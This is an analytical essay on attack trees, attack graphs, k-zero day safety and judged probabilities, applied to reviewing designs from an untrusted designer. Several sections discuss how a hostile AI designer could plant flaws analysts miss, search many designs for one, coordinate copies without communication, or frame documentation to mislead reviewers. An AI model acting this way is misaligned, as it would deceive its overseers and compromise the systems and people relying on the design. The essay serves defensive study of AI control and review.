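Suppose the company has installed the version check and rated the risk at 0.079, but the designer has left a further path open that costs $5,000 and succeeds with probability 0.9. It could be the repair routine or something nobody on the team has thought of. The true minimum cost is $5,000, and the true probability of a successful attack is

1 − (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

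| | Computed cost | True cost | Computed risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replay fix | $30,000 | $5,000 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| After the replay fix | $120,000 | $5,000 | 0.079 | 0.91 |

The fix lowers the computed risk by about nine percentage points but the true risk by less than one. The true risk was about five times the computed risk before the fix, and afterwards it is more than eleven times. If the company has missed an easy attack, its rating becomes more misleading as it deals better with the attacks it knows about.

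In any attack tree whose listed attacks all work and have the right values, omissions can make the computed minimum cost too high and the computed risk too low, but never the reverse. Let *A* be the set of all attacks that work against the design and *L* the set that the analysts listed, so that *L* is part of *A*. The cheapest attack in *A* costs no more than the cheapest in *L*, because *A* includes every attack in *L*. Whenever an attack in *L* succeeds, an attack in *A* has succeeded, so the probability that at least one attack succeeds is at least as high for *A* as for *L*. The argument doesn't require the attacks to be independent.

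Ordinary measurement errors can partly cancel each other out, but omissions of this kind accumulate because they all lower the risk rating. Analysts may also overestimate the risk by including attacks that would not work, as the students who used STRIDE sometimes did, or by overlooking a safeguard. A cautious team might overestimate everything on purpose. In the example, however, no plausible amount of caution about the signing key would have raised the rating from 0.079 to 0.91.

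An omission also does little harm if the missing attack is expensive and unlikely to succeed. A forgotten attack that costs $200,000 would not change the minimum cost. Accidental omissions may often be like this, since analysts tend to think of the easy attacks first. But an untrusted designer would have no reason to plant an expensive path if it could plant a cheap one.

An analyst can't tell from the arithmetic that a branch is missing. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this as necessary, possibly for months, though he accepts that people may still forget an attack. Shostack (2014), in a book chapter also titled *Attack Trees*, gives the example of pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and hitting it with a hammer. Drawing a tree may lead an analyst to ask how someone could open the safe without the combination, but that question may not lead to the nitrogen.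 Shostack adds that it is hard to know when the tree is finished, because nobody can know how many branches it should have.

Fault tree analysts have had the same problem for longer. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a fault tree covers only the faults that "are assessed to be realistic by the analyst". This limit is sensible for machines, whose failures don't depend on what the analyst considers realistic, but not for a designer who can deliberately choose a fault the analyst left out.

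The 1981 handbook's rule for not overlooking causes is to take one step at a time. In its example, component D should send a signal to E but fails to. A hasty analyst writes that D received no input, and so misses the possibility that D received an input but failed to pass it on. The right first step is to write that D gave no output, which leads to both possibilities.

The rule might well expose the repair routine. Suppose a client running version 9 installs version 8. The immediate cause is that the version check accepted the package. Either the check malfunctioned, the stored version number was 8 or lower, or there was no stored number. An analyst who then asks how the number could have disappeared has a good chance of finding the repair routine. But the rule helps only with components the analyst has included, and an untrusted designer can put an attack path through anything left out.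 In the handbook's example, the analyst agrees to neglect the wires between the components, which, according to the handbook, amounts to giving them a failure probability of zero.

### A designer who can choose among valid designs

Analysts could adjust a rating for missing paths if they knew how common such paths were. Suppose that 1% of the update service designs that would pass the company's check contain an exploitable path that its analysts would miss. An indifferent designer, one with no preference between designs with such a path and designs without, in effect picks a design at random, so its proposal has a 1% chance of containing such a path.

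A designer who wants such a path can keep drawing. If the designs are independent, the chance that none of the first *n* contains one is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 300 designs,

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The designer submits the one it has found. The company's check, the analysts and the quality of their work are the same in both cases, but the risk is 95% instead of 1%.

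Suppose the update service may still have a hidden path after the replay fix, and that an attack through it would again succeed with probability 0.9. Averaged over the chance that such a path exists, the risk of a successful attack is about 0.087 with the indifferent designer, close to the computed 0.079. With the designer who searches, it is about 0.87.

Better analysis reduces the 1%, but the designer can make up for it by searching more. The table gives the chance that the designer finds a path the analysts would miss.

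| Share of valid designs with such a path | 1 design | 30 designs | 300 designs | 3,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If the company's analysts learn to miss attack paths one-tenth as often, a designer can offset the improvement by searching ten times as many designs. Working out 3,000 designs by hand would be impractical for an engineer, but the extra work might be small for an AI.

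A company's past experience doesn't protect it from this effect. It may have reviewed a thousand designs from its own engineers and later learned that ten contained a path its analysts missed. This is good evidence for the 1% figure and for the risk in the next engineer's design, but it is little evidence of the risk from a designer who can choose a design from that 1%.

Even a small chance that the designer is malicious can raise the risk considerably. Suppose the company sees a 1% chance that the designer is searching for a hidden path and a 99% chance that it is indifferent. The overall risk is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 1.9%, which is almost double the 1% risk from an indifferent designer. If the chance that the designer is searching were 10%, the overall risk would be about 10%.

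The 95% figure rests on several strong assumptions, including that the 300 designs are independent. Designs by the same author tend to reuse the same architecture. If the 300 amounted to only 30 independent designs, the figure would be 26%, and if they were all minor variants of one design, it would be little more than 1%. A company can also lower the risk by making more of the decisions itself in the specification. If that left only ten independent designs to choose from, the designer would succeed about 10% of the time.

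The calculation also assumes that the designer can tell which paths are exploitable and which of those these particular analysts would miss. The second is harder, because the designer may never have seen the analysts work. Suppose that 5% of valid designs contain an exploitable path and that the analysts miss one such path in five, which gives the same 1% overall. A designer that can find exploitable paths but cannot tell which ones the analysts would miss is almost certain to find a design with an exploitable path among 300. If it submits that design, the analysts have a 20% chance of missing the path, which is far below 95% but still twenty times the risk from an indifferent designer. The 80% chance that the analysts catch the path may deter a designer that has something to lose from being caught, unless the path looks like an honest mistake.

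The calculation may understate the company's risk because it assumes the designer draws designs at random and inspects them. A capable designer could start from a flaw it expects the analysts to overlook and build a valid design around it, which might take one attempt instead of 300.

### What a tree can still do

Omissions shift a tree's ratings in only one direction, so some conclusions from the tree remain sound even if the designer is dishonest. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) lists three uses for the ratings: comparing designs, measuring the effect of defences, and checking whether a design meets its security requirements. An untrusted designer affects each use differently.

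Suppose the company requires that no attack cost less than $100,000. If the tree contains a correctly valued attack at $30,000, the design fails, and no attack the analysts missed could change that. If the cheapest attack in the tree costs $120,000, the company knows only that the attacks its analysts thought of are expensive enough. A tree can therefore justify rejecting an untrusted design, but it can't by itself justify approving one.

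Comparing defences for a single design is also fairly safe. Suppose the company can afford either the version check or a second reviewer who would halve the attacker's chance of escaping the build review. The version check would reduce the computed risk from 0.17 to 0.079, and the reviewer would reduce it to 0.14. With the hidden path included, the true figures would be 0.908 and 0.914. The version check is still the better choice, although either would make little difference. The order would change only if one of the defences also obstructed the hidden path.

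Schneier uses the safe to show how such comparisons work. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of an attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker will switch to threats. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, in *Attack–Defense Trees*, extend the method so that defences can appear at any level. In the update service's tree, analysts could put the version check under the replay attack and then ask what would defeat the check. This would lead them to the repair routine more directly than crossing out the replay attack would.

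Comparing designs from different authors is much less safe. Each design's tree leaves out different attacks, and a dishonest designer has probably closed the paths that analysts are likely to list, which improves the rating. If an AI's design scores 0.03 and a staff engineer's scores 0.08, the AI may have engineered its design better, or it may know better what goes into attack trees.

Trees also help analysts find assumptions. Schneier points out that the security of the email encryption program PGP might depend on nobody being able to bribe its programmers. Analysts can put back the steps they had ruled out on the designer's word, set the probability of each to 1, one at a time, and recalculate the risk rating. If the rating hardly changes, they don't need to trust the designer on that point, but if it rises sharply, they need to verify the point themselves before approving the design.

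Stamatelatos and colleagues say that fault trees and related methods have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. They emphasize serious accidents caused by a combination of common, nearly harmless events. A tree is well suited to finding such combinations, whether planted or accidental, once it includes each of their parts. For large networks, which may have thousands of parts, analysts leave this work to programs that generate attack graphs.

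## Attack graphs and counting unknown vulnerabilities

A program generates an attack graph from a description of the network and a list of possible attack steps, so analysts have to know the steps but don't have to think of the combinations. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Their report reprints a method that Sheyner and colleagues published in 2002 for automating the work.

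### Chaining attack steps

Sheyner and colleagues describe each step of an attack by its preconditions (what the attacker must already have and what must be true of the network) and its effects (postconditions). Two steps can chain together when the effects of one supply a precondition of the other. In their example, a network has two computers behind a firewall, and the second computer runs a database. The attacker starts outside and wants full administrative control of the second computer. An intrusion detection system watches traffic between the two computers and the outside world, but not between the computers themselves. One path through the graph has four steps.

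| Step | Main preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the remote login service on computer 1 | The service has a known flaw, and the attacker can reach it | Full control of computer 1 |
| Write a file to computer 2 through its file transfer service | The service is badly configured, and computer 1 can reach it | Computer 2 trusts computer 1 |
| Log in from computer 1 to computer 2 | Computer 2 trusts computer 1 | An ordinary user account on computer 2 |
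| Exploit a program on computer 2 | The attacker has a user account, and the program has a known flaw | Full control of computer 2 |

Sheyner and colleagues found all such paths with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for any that violate a stated property. Here the property is that the attacker never gains full control of computer 2 without setting off an alarm. An ordinary model checker stops at the first violation, so they modified one to report every violation. The modified checker took about five seconds on this network. When they added two computers and four attack steps, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections, and the program took two hours.

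*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a much faster tool. The tool assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, so it only has to accumulate facts about what the attacker can do. A scanner on each machine reports known flaws, a public database gives the effect of each flaw, and the firewall settings determine which machines can connect. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a suitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network. Under another, an attacker who can run code on a machine can reach everything that machine can reach. The tool applies these two rules in turn to follow an attack from machine to machine. It analysed a simulated network of 1,000 machines in under four seconds.

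On a real network with 700 users, MulVAL found that a flaw in an image-processing library exposed users' files to outsiders, and the administrators fixed it. The same machines had three other known flaws, but an attacker needed a local account to exploit them. The administrators trusted everyone with an account, so they could leave those flaws unpatched and avoid restarting the machines.

Analysts can also attach probabilities to the steps. Sheyner and colleagues gave each step a chance of detection, such as 0.8 for the attack on the login service. An algorithm computed the attacker's best choice in every state. The best plan was to take over computer 1 first, because the detection system would detect nothing after that. The attacker then had a 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 chance of succeeding unnoticed. Monitoring the traffic between the two computers would reduce this to 0.025, while installing detection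 software on computer 2 would reduce it only to 0.16. The method is useful for comparing defences, but Sheyner and colleagues say that they assigned the probabilities arbitrarily.

### Why a planted path is missing from the graph

Sheyner and colleagues prove that their graphs contain every attack possible in the model. But the model includes only the steps that someone has listed, so an attack that needs even one unlisted step does not appear. For tools like MulVAL, the list comes largely from databases of reported vulnerabilities. If an AI has just designed a component, nobody has had a chance to report a flaw in it. The graph will therefore look the same whether the component is sound or contains a planted flaw.

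A designer could plant a path made entirely of listed steps, such as a careless firewall rule that exposes an unpatched machine. The program would find it, probably more reliably than a person would. An untrusted designer who knows that the company uses attack graphs therefore needs at least one unlisted step to avoid detection. Sheyner and colleagues hoped their technique would discover unexpected attacks, and it can, but only those that combine steps already in the model.

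Some attacks also exploit software that is working normally. MulVAL has rules for network file sharing because system administrators told its developers that file sharing had contributed to many intrusions. To find the rollback attack on the update service, MulVAL would need a rule stating that clients accept any package with a valid signature. That rule is easy to write once someone has thought of the attack.

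Accidental flaws are often missing too. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a two-day exercise. Two teams of security specialists used publicly available tools to attack 199 machines in the networks of eight fictitious organisations. They took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had predicted they couldn't, more than three times the rate for machines it had predicted they could.

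Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame inaccurate scanning and the way MulVAL interprets vulnerability information, and they see little reason to doubt its logic. They cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of a network's vulnerabilities. The exercise was unusually favourable to attackers in some ways, since the software was out of date and the simulated users opened every attachment. But a machine's absence from the graph was poor evidence that it was safe, even though nobody had tried to hide flaws from the scanner.

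### The definition of k-zero day safety

MulVAL can also test a network against flaws that nobody has reported. It adds an imaginary flaw to one program at a time, or to two at once, and checks whether an attack becomes possible. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, it took 12 seconds to try every program and 273 seconds to try every pair.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, in *k-Zero Day Safety*, turn this idea into a measure of security. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the defenders when an attacker uses it. They assume that nobody can measure how likely such flaws are, so they count how many different ones an attacker would need. They assume that any network-accessible service could contain one, and so could firewalls and other security services. To exploit it, the attacker needs a connection to the service and some privilege on the machine the connection comes from.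 In the worst case, the attacker can then obtain any privilege on the target.

Let *a* be the asset that the company wants to protect, and let *q* be a sequence of attack steps that reaches it. Let *N*(*q*) be the size of the largest set of zero-day exploits in *q* in which no two are similar. Then

*k*(*a*) = the minimum of *N*(*q*) over all sequences *q* that reach *a*.

Known vulnerabilities don't count toward *k*, so *k* is 0 if an attacker can reach the asset using only them. If *k* is 3, an attacker can't reach the asset with just two zero-day vulnerabilities.

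Two exploits are similar, and count as one, if they use the same vulnerability, as when two machines run the same remote login software. They are also similar if one directly gives the attacker the privilege that the other would obtain, because nothing isolates the exploited service from the rest of the machine.

Suppose the company wants to protect the update service's signing key. Outsiders can reach only the distribution server, the distribution server can reach only the log, and the log can reach the signing service. If these three components run different software, and no route through the firewalls takes fewer flaws, *k* is 3. If the log and the signing service use the same database program, one flaw may compromise both, and *k* falls to 2. If all three components depend on one flawed program, *k* is 1.

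Finding the exact value of *k* is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest attack in a tree with shared steps. But a program can check fairly quickly whether an attacker needs at least some small fixed number of flaws, and this may be all the company wants to know. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that even generating the complete graph is often infeasible for a large network. Their algorithms build only the parts they need. They first test a lower bound on *k*, then estimate an upper bound, and calculate the exact value only if the upper bound is small enough.

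In one case study by Wang and colleagues, an attacker can take over a file server with two zero-day vulnerabilities. The administrators want to add a backup server and consider three locations. At the first, *k* stays at 2 because the flaw that gives access to the file server also gives access to the backup. The second location can be reached from a web server with a known flaw, and the administrators would have to change the firewall rules to let the backup connect to the file server. An attacker could then enter through the known flaw and use a single zero-day vulnerability on both the backup and the file server, so *k* falls to 1. At the third location, *k* rises to 3.

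If an untrusted designer proposed the second location, the proposal would look like a sensible precaution. The calculation would expose the danger without anyone having to guess which flaw the designer had in mind. This is an advantage over an attack tree, whose rating depends on analysts thinking of each attack.

### Three flaws with one author

The metric treats a higher *k* as safer because an attacker is unlikely to have several usable flaws in the same network at once. In an earlier version of *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues note that this likelihood falls exponentially as *k* rises if the flaws are independent and equally likely. They decline to make that assumption because they regard the discovery of flaws as chaotic. But a high *k* means a low risk only if some assumption of this kind holds.

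Suppose that each of the three components on the way to the signing key has a 0.05 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three exist is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that one designer produced all three components, and that the company sees a 0.05 chance that this designer is hostile and has planted a usable flaw in each. The chance of three flaws is then about 0.05, which is 400 times higher. The table adds the small chance that an honest designer makes all the necessary mistakes by accident.

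| Flaws needed | Chance if all flaws are independent | Chance if one author may be hostile | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0975 | about 2 times |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0524 | about 21 times |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0501 | about 400 times |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.0500 | about 8,000 times |

Each additional barrier makes an attack twenty times less likely if the flaws are independent, but if all the barriers have a single author, the risk never falls below the chance that the author is hostile. Even if that chance were as low as 0.001, three flaws would still be nine times as likely as they would be if they were independent.

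The calculation assumes that a hostile author always succeeds. If each planted flaw had a 50% chance of getting past the analysts, independently of the others, the chance of three usable flaws would be about 0.0064, still about 50 times the figure obtained by treating flaws as independent.

A shared author also changes what the company should conclude when it finds a flaw. If flaws are independent, finding one in the distribution server leaves the chance that the other two components are both flawed at 1 in 400. If all three components share a possibly hostile author, finding that flaw raises the chance to about 51%. Fixing the flaw and continuing as before would then be a serious mistake, even if the flaw looked accidental.

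Attackers can break the assumption without a designer's help. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, spread using four zero-day vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that critical networks face several unknown flaws at once, and they suggest requiring a larger *k* when more such flaws are in circulation. Raising *k* is a sensible response to an attacker who collects flaws one by one, but it does little against a designer who can add a flaw to every new barrier.

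### Counting authors instead of flaws

Analysts could repair the metric by treating flaws in any two components by the same untrusted designer as similar, just as the metric treats flaws in components that run the same software. Wang and colleagues do not propose this repair. All of one designer's components would then count as a single unknown. For the signing key, *k* would fall from 3 to 1. If a staff engineer independently designed the log, *k* would be 2, and with three independent designers it would be 3.

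The earlier version of the metric also lets analysts attach a probability to similarity and calculate the average number of distinct flaws, but that average would be misleading here. With a 0.05 chance that one hostile author is behind all three flaws, the average is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9. *k* would drop by about 3% when the risk had risen 400-fold. Counting the designer as a single unknown avoids this problem.

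Even a *k* of 1 may overstate the design's security. Wang and colleagues model an insider attack by giving the attacker a privilege from the start, and a hostile designer might have arranged the equivalent, such as a hidden administrator's account, in which case *k* could be 0. They warn, though, that assuming an insider on every machine makes every network look equally bad and doesn't help anyone improve a network. Their model also excludes attacks that need no network connection, such as a "time bomb" that goes off on a set date, which a hostile designer could also plant.

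Independent authors help only if the company assigns them to the right components. In another of Wang and colleagues' case studies, three web servers run the same software, and behind them is a machine with a remote login service. Installing different software on each web server does not change *k*, because an attacker needs to break into only one of them before attacking the login service. The same applies to authors. If three authors each produced one web server, and one of them also produced the login service, *k* would still be 1, because that author's two components would form a complete path. Two authors, one for all the web servers and one for the login service, would give a *k* of 2.

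### What independence would require of AI designers

A company could ask three AI systems to design the three components, but separate conversations with one model would not make three independent authors. If the model tended to plant flaws, it would presumably do so in every conversation. The copies might be able to coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. Variants trained from the same original model could also share the tendency.

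Models from different companies are a better choice, but they may have learned from much of the same text, including the same insecure code examples. This could lead honest models to make the same mistakes. One model may also have learned from another's output, which would make the two partly related even if their developers had no connection.

Suppose that each of the three AI designers has a 0.05 chance of being hostile, and let *s* be the chance that their behaviour has a common origin, so that either all of them are hostile or none are. If hostile designers always plant a usable flaw and honest ones never leave one by accident, the chance of three flaws is

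0.05*s* + 0.000125(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.1, this comes to about 0.0051, or 41 times the figure for full independence. To keep the risk from more than doubling, *s* would have to be below about 1 in 400. It is hard to see how a company could show that *s* is that low. It could give all three systems the same design tasks and count how often they made the same mistakes, but this would mostly measure honest errors, since a hostile system might behave well throughout the test.

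Even with *s* at 0.1, partial independence cuts the risk to about a tenth of what it would be with a single author. The company would reduce the risk further by giving one of the components to a human engineer with no access to the AI systems' work, since an AI and a person are less likely to share a reason for planting matching flaws. The engineer would have to design the component from the specification, because someone who started from an AI's draft might copy a flaw from it.

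Someone also has to decide how the components connect. If one AI decides this, it can create an attack path that exploits no flaw in any single component, even if the components have independent authors. The company could have its own staff decide instead, but they would have to understand the whole system well enough to do so.

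## Judged probabilities: pruned fault trees and the US bioterrorism assessment

A company can count flaws or authors without estimating any probabilities, but a risk rating needs two numbers that analysts have to judge because no program can look them up. One is a weight for the attacks that nobody has listed, and the other is the probability that an opponent will choose a particular attack. Psychologists have used a question about cars to test how well people judge the first. A dispute over how the US government assessed the risk of bioterrorism centred on the second.

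### Why a car will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", covered every cause not listed separately. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and divided the delays among the branches.

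One group of 93 college students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the six main branches. Everyone was told that the tree had a catch-all because the listed categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people who saw a pruned fault tree moved too little of the missing branches' probability into the catch-all branch, "other". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". People who saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have attributed 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8% to "other", but they attributed only 14.0%. The paper also gives results for another pruned tree and for a group of professional mechanics.

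| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and the share due in their row comes from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That may be slightly harsh, since the mechanics gave the catch-all about half the share due, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. But the groups were small, and giving it only half is still a large error for professional mechanics.

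The "share due" also comes from other people's judgments, not records of actual breakdowns. The experiment shows that people's answers depended on which branches they saw, but it does not show which group judged car breakdowns more accurately.

Students shifted the missing branches' probability to the branches that remained. For instance, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among students whose tree lacked the starting system. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. The equivalent in a security review would be to underrate the design's overall risk and focus too much on the attacks already listed.

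How the tree divided the causes also mattered. Adding detail to a branch made little difference, but people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it was presented as two branches instead of one. An untrusted designer that supplies the documentation might exploit this by describing a well-protected signing service as four separate subsystems and putting the repair routine, along with much else, under "client maintenance". Analysts who adopted those headings would probably give the signing service too much weight.

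### Why people underestimate the catch-all

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, by Russo and Kolzow (1994), tested three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come to mind easily. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition may not think of ignition problems. The second is ambiguity. A participant who thinks of a loose wire might count it under "battery" when it belongs to a branch the experimenters removed. The third is credibility. Participants may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree left out nothing important.

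Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguous categories or causes added to it. Participants had definite expectations about what a credible tree should look like, but these expectations caused none of the underestimation.

The result on credibility suggests that when a company reviews an untrusted design, warning its analysts not to trust the designer would do little by itself to keep them from underestimating the catch-all. Suspicious analysts still have to think of the missing attacks. Having them list possible attacks before they see any of the designer's diagrams seems more promising.

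Similar ambiguity can arise in security. An analyst who thinks of the rollback attack could believe that a safeguard under one of the STRIDE headings already covers it. The analyst would then leave its weight out of the catch-all without adding it anywhere else.

### Adding an "all other attacks" branch

Analysts could add a catch-all branch to the update service's attack tree. Let *q* be the probability that some unlisted attack succeeds. With the version check in place, the listed attacks have a combined risk of 0.079, so if unlisted attacks are independent of them, the total is

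1 − 0.921(1 − *q*).

If the analysts set *q* at 0.05, the rating rises to about 0.13. If the company remembers the students and triples the estimate to 0.15, the rating is about 0.22. That corrects substantially for ordinary forgetfulness, but it is still far below the 0.91 that results when the tree is missing a cheap, reliable path.

The right value of *q* also depends on who designed the service. In the earlier example, where 1% of valid designs contain a path the analysts would miss, *q* is about 0.009 for an indifferent designer and 0.86 for one who searches 300 designs. The analysts could not work out which value to use by studying the tree. A mechanic has an easier task, because the unlisted causes of car trouble occur at a fairly stable rate.

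Using the same catch-all value for every design would not help the company choose between designers, because the designs would stay in the same order. In the earlier comparison, an AI's design scored 0.03 and a staff engineer's 0.08. If the company sets *q* at 0.10 for the AI and 0.01 for the engineer, the scores become about 0.13 and 0.09, and the engineer's design becomes the safer choice. The ranking then depends mostly on how much the company trusts each designer. It would be better to state this openly than to include it in a score that looks like a finding about the design.

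Using a range for *q* would be more honest than a single figure, but experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation collapse. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed a major US study of nuclear reactor safety was "certain" that the study's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

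A company could measure its own analysts' error by repeating the car experiment. It would remove several branches from a finished attack tree for an older system and ask a new team to estimate the probability of "all other attacks". If the team's estimate were a third of what it should be, the company would have a reason to triple such estimates for its own engineers' work. But the test can only use attacks that somebody eventually thought of, so it would reveal little about a path that a designer had chosen because nobody would think of it.

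### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the danger they posed if used by terrorists. A 2004 presidential directive required such assessments every two years to guide biodefence spending. Unlike a fault tree, the event tree DHS used starts with an initial event and branches forward through what could follow.

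The event tree ran from the terrorists' decision to attack to the consequences of the attack. Experts assigned a probability to each step, such as selecting a target, selecting a pathogen and acquiring it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a scenario, and multiplying that by the scenario's consequences gives the expected harm. If the experts put the chance of selecting a particular target at 0.05, the chance of selecting a particular pathogen at 0.1 and the chance of acquiring it at 0.2, and the attack would then kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 100.

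DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identified mathematical and statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how DHS had represented terrorists' behaviour. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), five members of the review committee illustrated the last problem with the September 11 attacks. Before the attacks, experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these would have given a tiny probability and made the threat look insignificant, although al-Qaeda chose its target and weapon deliberately.

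The analogy needs some care, because a small probability for one precise scenario is not a mistake when there are thousands of possible scenarios. Their combined probability could still have been large. The more serious problem arises when analysts use fixed probabilities to choose a defence, because the attacker can respond to that defence.

The update service gives a small example. Suppose its analysts expect an attacker to try stealing the signing key with probability 0.3, going through the build server with probability 0.3, and replaying an old version with probability 0.4. With the chances of success estimated for each attack, the risk is

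0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.064.

The version check reduces the last term to zero, so the computed risk falls to 0.024. But an attacker who notices the check will stop trying replay, and the best remaining attack succeeds with probability 0.06. For an attacker who always picks the best option, the risk therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.06, a 40% reduction. The calculation with fixed probabilities overstates this as a reduction of more than 60%.

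A draft of the council's report therefore recommended that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

### What the attacker may know

Fixed probabilities can be misleading even if the attacker never sees the defence, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks. Both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing each toll to 200,000. The attacker can make only one attempt and cares only about whether it succeeds.

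Based on the information both sides share, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. He then uses B if it would (a 60% chance) and otherwise tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. If he can investigate both attacks, and prefers A when both would succeed, he will use A when it works (30%) and B when only B works (0.7 × 0.6 = 42%). The expected deaths follow from these figures.

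| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3 in the three rows, although the defender knows the same facts in each. Better experts could not give the defender the right probability unless they also knew what the attacker could investigate. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities that the attacker's knowledge might produce. In this example, that defence is light protection against both attacks, although it doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can find out nothing.

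An untrusted designer is closer to the bottom row than most terrorists are, because it knows the design in detail, may have tested it thoroughly, and does not have to accept the analysts' estimates of success.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Much of US homeland security planning used a simple formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack would succeed, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Before he wrote with Brown, Cox had argued that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, doesn't help a defender allocate its spending well, and doesn't show the costs and benefits of different decisions.

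A server whose protection is down at random on half of all nights illustrates the correlation problem. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 when the protection is down and 0.1 when it is up, so the average vulnerability is 0.5. An attacker checks each night and attacks only when the protection is down. Analysts who multiply the 0.5 chance of an attack by the average vulnerability get 0.25, but the true chance of a successful attack on any night is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The formula is correct if vulnerability means the chance of success on the nights the attacker chooses, but analysts then need to know how he chooses them.

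Records of past attacks may not solve the problem. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical history in which elite and ordinary attackers have used two methods.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker. A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that A is about four times as dangerous and would strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push elite attackers towards B, the proportion of attacks that succeed will rise.

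Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the method in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They hold that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that all probabilities, whether for terrorism, earthquakes or machines, depend on what the person assigning them knows. They accept that terrorists may adapt to defences, and suggest game theory and other tools to help address this.

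In its response to the draft report, DHS (2008) said the intelligence experts had taken terrorists' aims and decision processes into account when they gave their probabilities. A simpler method that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. DHS also objected to the proposed alternatives because they assumed terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, which the US government itself could not always predict after a decade of modelling. Any realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, and nobody had that data.

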